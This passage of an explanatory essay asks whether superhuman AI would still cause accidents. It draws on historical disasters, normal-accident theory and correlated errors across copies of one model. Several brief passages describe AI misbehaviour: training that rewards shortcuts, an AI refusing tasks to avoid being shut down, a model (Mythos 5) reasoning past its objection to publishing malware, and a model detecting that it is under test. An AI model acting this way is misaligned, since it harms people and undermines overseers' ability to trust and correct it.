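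NASA tolerated damaged O-rings because it compared each flight with the last one and because people's careers were tied to the schedule. An AI could compare every anomaly with the original design standard. However, training that accidentally rewards shortcuts resembles the process Diane Vaughan described at NASA, and a more capable model would find more shortcuts.

Kroll and colleagues describe a partial remedy from large internet companies, which decide in advance how much failure they will accept and delay new features once they exceed it. A service promised to work 99.9 percent of the time, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Executives can still override the limit, much as NASA's managers waived theirs, but they have to justify doing so in a written review.

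### The incompetence gap

Some writers on AI risk expect mistakes at every level of ability, because anybody acquiring a skill attempts tasks they cannot yet do reliably and learns from the failures. These writers call the distance between what an agent attempts and what it does reliably the "incompetence gap". A more capable agent can do harder tasks reliably, but it also attempts harder tasks, so the gap remains. A superhuman AI might never make a mistake in a school laboratory and still make one in a new branch of physics. The accident could be larger than any that people can cause, and people might not recognise the mistake in time to step in.

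The CFC disaster fits this account, since Midgley's skill led him to a substance whose effects nobody could have looked up. But an agent can also learn from other people's failures, and knowledge reduces the number of failures it needs. Those who expect a gap accept this, but reply that the knowledge came from people trying things, so none of it covers a radically new task. Their critics think existing records contain many answers nobody has extracted, and the history of human disasters partly supports them. For example, the 1953 trial data on DES contained evidence of harm, but nobody reanalysed them for 25 years.

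Another objection compares people with chimpanzees. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, but such mistakes don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with people. This shows that a fallible AI could still be powerful, which those who expect the gap don't deny. They think this combination makes AI more dangerous. Wiles's error was on paper and harmed nobody, but a system that could defeat people on purpose might also kill them by accident.

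The most ambitious reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would simulate the world so accurately that it would make almost no mistakes. A simulation may contain millions of identical parts that follow the same few rules, so it has few parameters to get wrong and needs little data to estimate them. The system could simulate atoms to learn how molecules behave, then use a simpler model of molecules to simulate cells, and continue up to people and societies. A defender of this view admits an exception for more intelligent AIs, which nobody can safely simulate because simulating one amounts to building it.

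A simulation can still be wrong because its builder left something out. The models that failed to predict the ozone hole, for example, did not include reactions on cloud particles. Small errors also grow in some systems. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about 1,000. Simulation would probably have helped more with thalidomide, where the damage began with one molecule binding to one protein, than with cane toads.

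An AI may also have its own reasons to avoid disaster. It might refuse tasks it can't do reliably if an accident would destroy it or lead people to shut it down. This is a good reason to expect some caution, but only about risks that the AI recognises. Having a personal stake did not stop Midgley from poisoning himself with lead, or Bear Stearns executives from losing their own money. An AI with copies stored elsewhere might also lose less in an accident than a pilot does.

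### Harm that appears late

The harm caused by DES took decades to discover because the daughters of women who took it had to grow up first. A superhuman AI would also have to wait for such harm to appear before observing it. But it might predict the harm, as Molina and Rowland did with ozone depletion, or notice a faint signal sooner than people would, such as the low ozone values that NASA's software flagged as errors.

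If AI speeds up the introduction of new products but not the detection of slow harms, more products will be in use before anyone could have detected such harms. Their number is the number introduced each year multiplied by the years detection takes. An industry that introduces 5 new chemicals a year and needs 20 years to detect a slow harm has 100 such chemicals in use. If AI helps it introduce 50 a year, it will have 1,000.

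Maas argues that operators learn a lot from near misses but may not recognise one in a system whose workings they can't see, so a good safety record may not help them much in predicting an accident.

### Normal accidents with AI

Maas applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. He argues that AI systems are complex, because nobody can fully trace how a neural network reaches its output, and often tightly coupled, because they act faster than people can intervene. Extra safety software adds parts that can fail. People also trust it too much, as when Patriot missile operators in the 2003 Iraq war approved shooting down friendly aircraft.

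He allows for two exceptions. One is when a slow human institution stands between the AI's output and any irreversible action, as when a judge considers a computer's estimate of risk. The other is in fields such as healthcare, where everyone involved has an interest in safety and in sharing what they learn. Neither protection applies on a battlefield, where he fears that competing systems could escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them.

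In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) classed the AI of the time as one of Perrow's complex but loosely coupled systems, because few products connected one model to another. They expected future AI to become tightly coupled. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged messages, which suggests that this is happening. Bianchi and colleagues also pointed to two other dangers. Almost anybody can obtain AI models, unlike reactors, and the models are accurate only up to a certain level. To loosen the coupling, they suggested that a car controlled through a language model should ask the driver to confirm each operation.

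Bianchi and colleagues are less convincing when they say that a normal accident with AI is only a matter of time. They cite Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded the way Perrow had outlined, but Perrow did not count it as a true system accident. Their claim is also as hard to refute as Perrow's own.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes faults between the components of a real AI system, which one person ran with the help of an AI engineer. The system had 4,286 component tests but still had five incidents in a single week. The fault was often tiny, such as one line in a registry. Tests cover only the combinations someone has thought of, and 100 parts can combine in 2<sup>100</sup> ways. This was one system, so its incident rate is weak evidence about others.

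A superhuman engineer would imagine many more of these combinations. But it would probably also build larger systems, and its own models would be among the hardest parts to understand. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that networks of models could fail even if each model behaved perfectly. Leveson's example of a Mars lander that failed even though every part worked as designed shows that this can happen in machines generally. Nobody has shown how common such failures would be among capable AI agents, which, unlike the lander's parts, could warn each other.

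Kroll and colleagues think that asking what a superhuman model would do draws attention away from the real danger. By "AI system" they mean the model together with the people, companies and incentives around it, and they object to discussing risk from AI separately from these. On their account, the companies already have the causes of the old disasters: managers reward releases, safety reviewers cannot veto them, and good test scores are mistaken for safety. The accidents of 2026 support this account, since Anthropic and its contractor had each misunderstood the other's part of a test. The account will be less complete if AI models take over testing, reviewing and managing, because those models might repeat the companies' failures or correct them, depending on their own abilities and aims.

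### Many copies, one mistake

Shared mistakes could be a much worse problem for AI than for human experts. Doctors rarely all make the same mistake at once because they differ in training, experience and temperament, but copies of one AI model have no such differences. Human experts can share mistakes too, as the rating agencies did when they relied on similar assumptions about mortgages.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an adviser with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of making a certain disastrous error. If the advisers are independent people, about one hospital a year suffers the error. If they are copies of one AI that respond in the same way to the same new drug, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all the hospitals suffer it together. The average number of errors is the same, but hospitals that all suffer the error together can't send patients to each other.

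*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research on this problem. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each organisation separately but leave society worse off if all of them adopt it. Different models can also err alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The models had probably learned from much of the same text.

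Some of this similarity comes from the questions. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that many models get hard questions wrong, so how much excess agreement researchers find depends on what they assume about difficulty and which models they compare. Forecasts are an extreme case, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong.

Greater ability would make AI systems' mistakes rarer but not more independent of each other. If the best models are very expensive to train, there may also be fewer different models. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that very similar, closely connected agents may pass on and amplify errors. However, a developer can correct all copies of a model at once. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in little over an hour, whereas doctors took many years to stop prescribing DES.

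### Rivals and outsiders

Competitive pressure comes from having rivals, and being more capable doesn't remove them. Boeing had excellent engineers and still hurried to match Airbus. A superhuman AI working for one company would face pressure from another company's AI, and Maas expects such races to push even well-meaning developers towards releasing systems they have barely tested. The best hope is that more capable systems would be better at reaching and checking agreements, so that nobody loses by being careful, but their owners might not want such agreements.

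Harm to outsiders depends on what the decision-maker cares about, as DuPont's handling of PFOA showed. Whether a superhuman AI would behave like DuPont depends on its aims, and people have argued for more than a decade over whether intelligence alone would improve those aims.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, considers the AI that Pinker also discussed, which is told to make people happy and decides to drug them all. Loosemore says this story assumes an AI that treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He argues that a very intelligent AI would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its searches incomplete, so when its builders protested, it would realise that its reasoning had gone wrong. He predicts that it would fix this by redesigning itself to weigh many considerations at once, as human minds do. In 2014 he claimed that even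 the worst design of this kind would never become a menace, but a later version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says only that the AI would become "(probably) safer".

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered an earlier form of this argument in 2013. He pointed out that an AI might bear people no malice and understand exactly what they meant, but not care. Programmers have to give an AI its aims while it is still too simple to grasp human values. By the time it understands what they wanted, it already has other aims and no reason to give them up. Similarly, people know that their desires evolved because they helped spread genes, and they use contraception anyway.

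Loosemore also gives the example of a gardening AI whose planner concludes that it must pick strawberries with a flamethrower, though the AI can predict that only charcoal will reach the kitchen. It would surely change that plan, because the plan fails to deliver strawberries. But a plan to make people happy by drugging them succeeds if the AI's aim really is the brain state the drug produces. Doubting its own reasoning would lead the AI to check whether the drug works, not whether that kind of happiness was the right aim. So Loosemore gives a good reason to expect few blunders by the AI's own standards, but he needs a further argument that it would adopt our standards.

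Language models have changed the debate. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* presents the view that AI turned out to grasp common sense easily and mostly does what people intend. It also gives the reply from Bensinger's side that getting AI to care had always been the hard part. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that today's models learn what helpfulness and honesty mean from human writing, very early in their development. This weakens Bensinger's point about timing, since developers no longer have to define human values for a system that cannot understand them. But the essay acknowledges that a model can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. Mythos 5, for example, wrote down the objection to publishing its malware and then talked itself out of that objection.

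### What would settle each question

Researchers can already test for most of these causes in current models. Comparing several generations of models would be more informative, because a cause that weakens steadily as models become more capable is less likely to affect a superhuman system.

| Cause | What to observe |
|---|---|
| Lapses | Whether an agent makes more errors per hour late in a task that lasts for weeks |
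| Scattered knowledge | Whether an AI with all of a company's records finds hazards that no employee has pieced together |
| Tolerated warnings | Whether an agent still applies the original limit after hundreds of harmless breaches |
| Overconfidence | How often the truth falls outside a model's 98 percent range on questions that nobody could answer at the time |
| Untested territory | Whether its predictions for the first trial of a new drug, material or machine come true |
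| Late feedback | Whether a model trained only on text from before 1974 can work out that CFCs threaten the ozone layer |
| Interactions | Whether groups of agents have more accidents than the record of each agent alone implies |
| Shared mistakes | Whether models from different developers make the same errors more often than human experts do |
| Competitive pressure | Whether developers hold back models that fail safety tests while their rivals release theirs |
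| Harm to outsiders | Whether an agent avoids harming strangers when that is costly and it believes nobody will find out |

The last observation is the hardest to make, because a capable model may detect that it is being tested. For the CFC test, researchers would have to keep every later document out of the training text. This is difficult, but it prevents hindsight from affecting the result.

### A fleet of agents

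Bianchi and colleagues observe that a faster model with the same error rate makes more errors in the same time. The expected-harm formula used for airliners also shows when a safer model would still do more damage. In the example below, which uses invented figures, 10,000 agents each carry out 1,000 tasks a year, and their model is then replaced with one that has a tenth of the accident rate.

| | Old model | New model, modest expansion | New model, large expansion |
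|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 10 million | 30 million | 200 million |
| Accidents per million tasks | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accidents per year | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| Average harm per accident | $2 million | $4 million | $20 million |
| Total harm per year | $20 million | $12 million | $400 million |

In the modest expansion, people give the new agents three times as many tasks, and an accident does twice the damage. Total damage falls because this sixfold increase is smaller than the tenfold improvement in safety. In the large expansion, people give the agents 20 times as many tasks, in places where an accident does ten times the damage. Total damage rises twentyfold because the tenfold improvement in safety only partly offsets this 200-fold increase.

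The calculation leaves out the accidents people would have caused without the agents. If people had done the same 200 million tasks, with one accident per million and the same harm per accident, they would have caused 200 accidents instead of 20. The expansion therefore adds to the world's total harm only if people would have left more than nine-tenths of those tasks undone.

A large fleet also produces evidence quickly. It completes 30 million tasks in about eight weeks, and in that time its managers should expect about three accidents if the new model is as safe as they think, or about 30 if it is no better than the old one. This check works when accidents happen independently. If a fault shared by all the copies instead causes 200 accidents at once every ten years, the average is still 20 a year, but the managers would probably see no accidents for eight weeks, and perhaps for several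 years, before a single failure caused $4 billion of damage.
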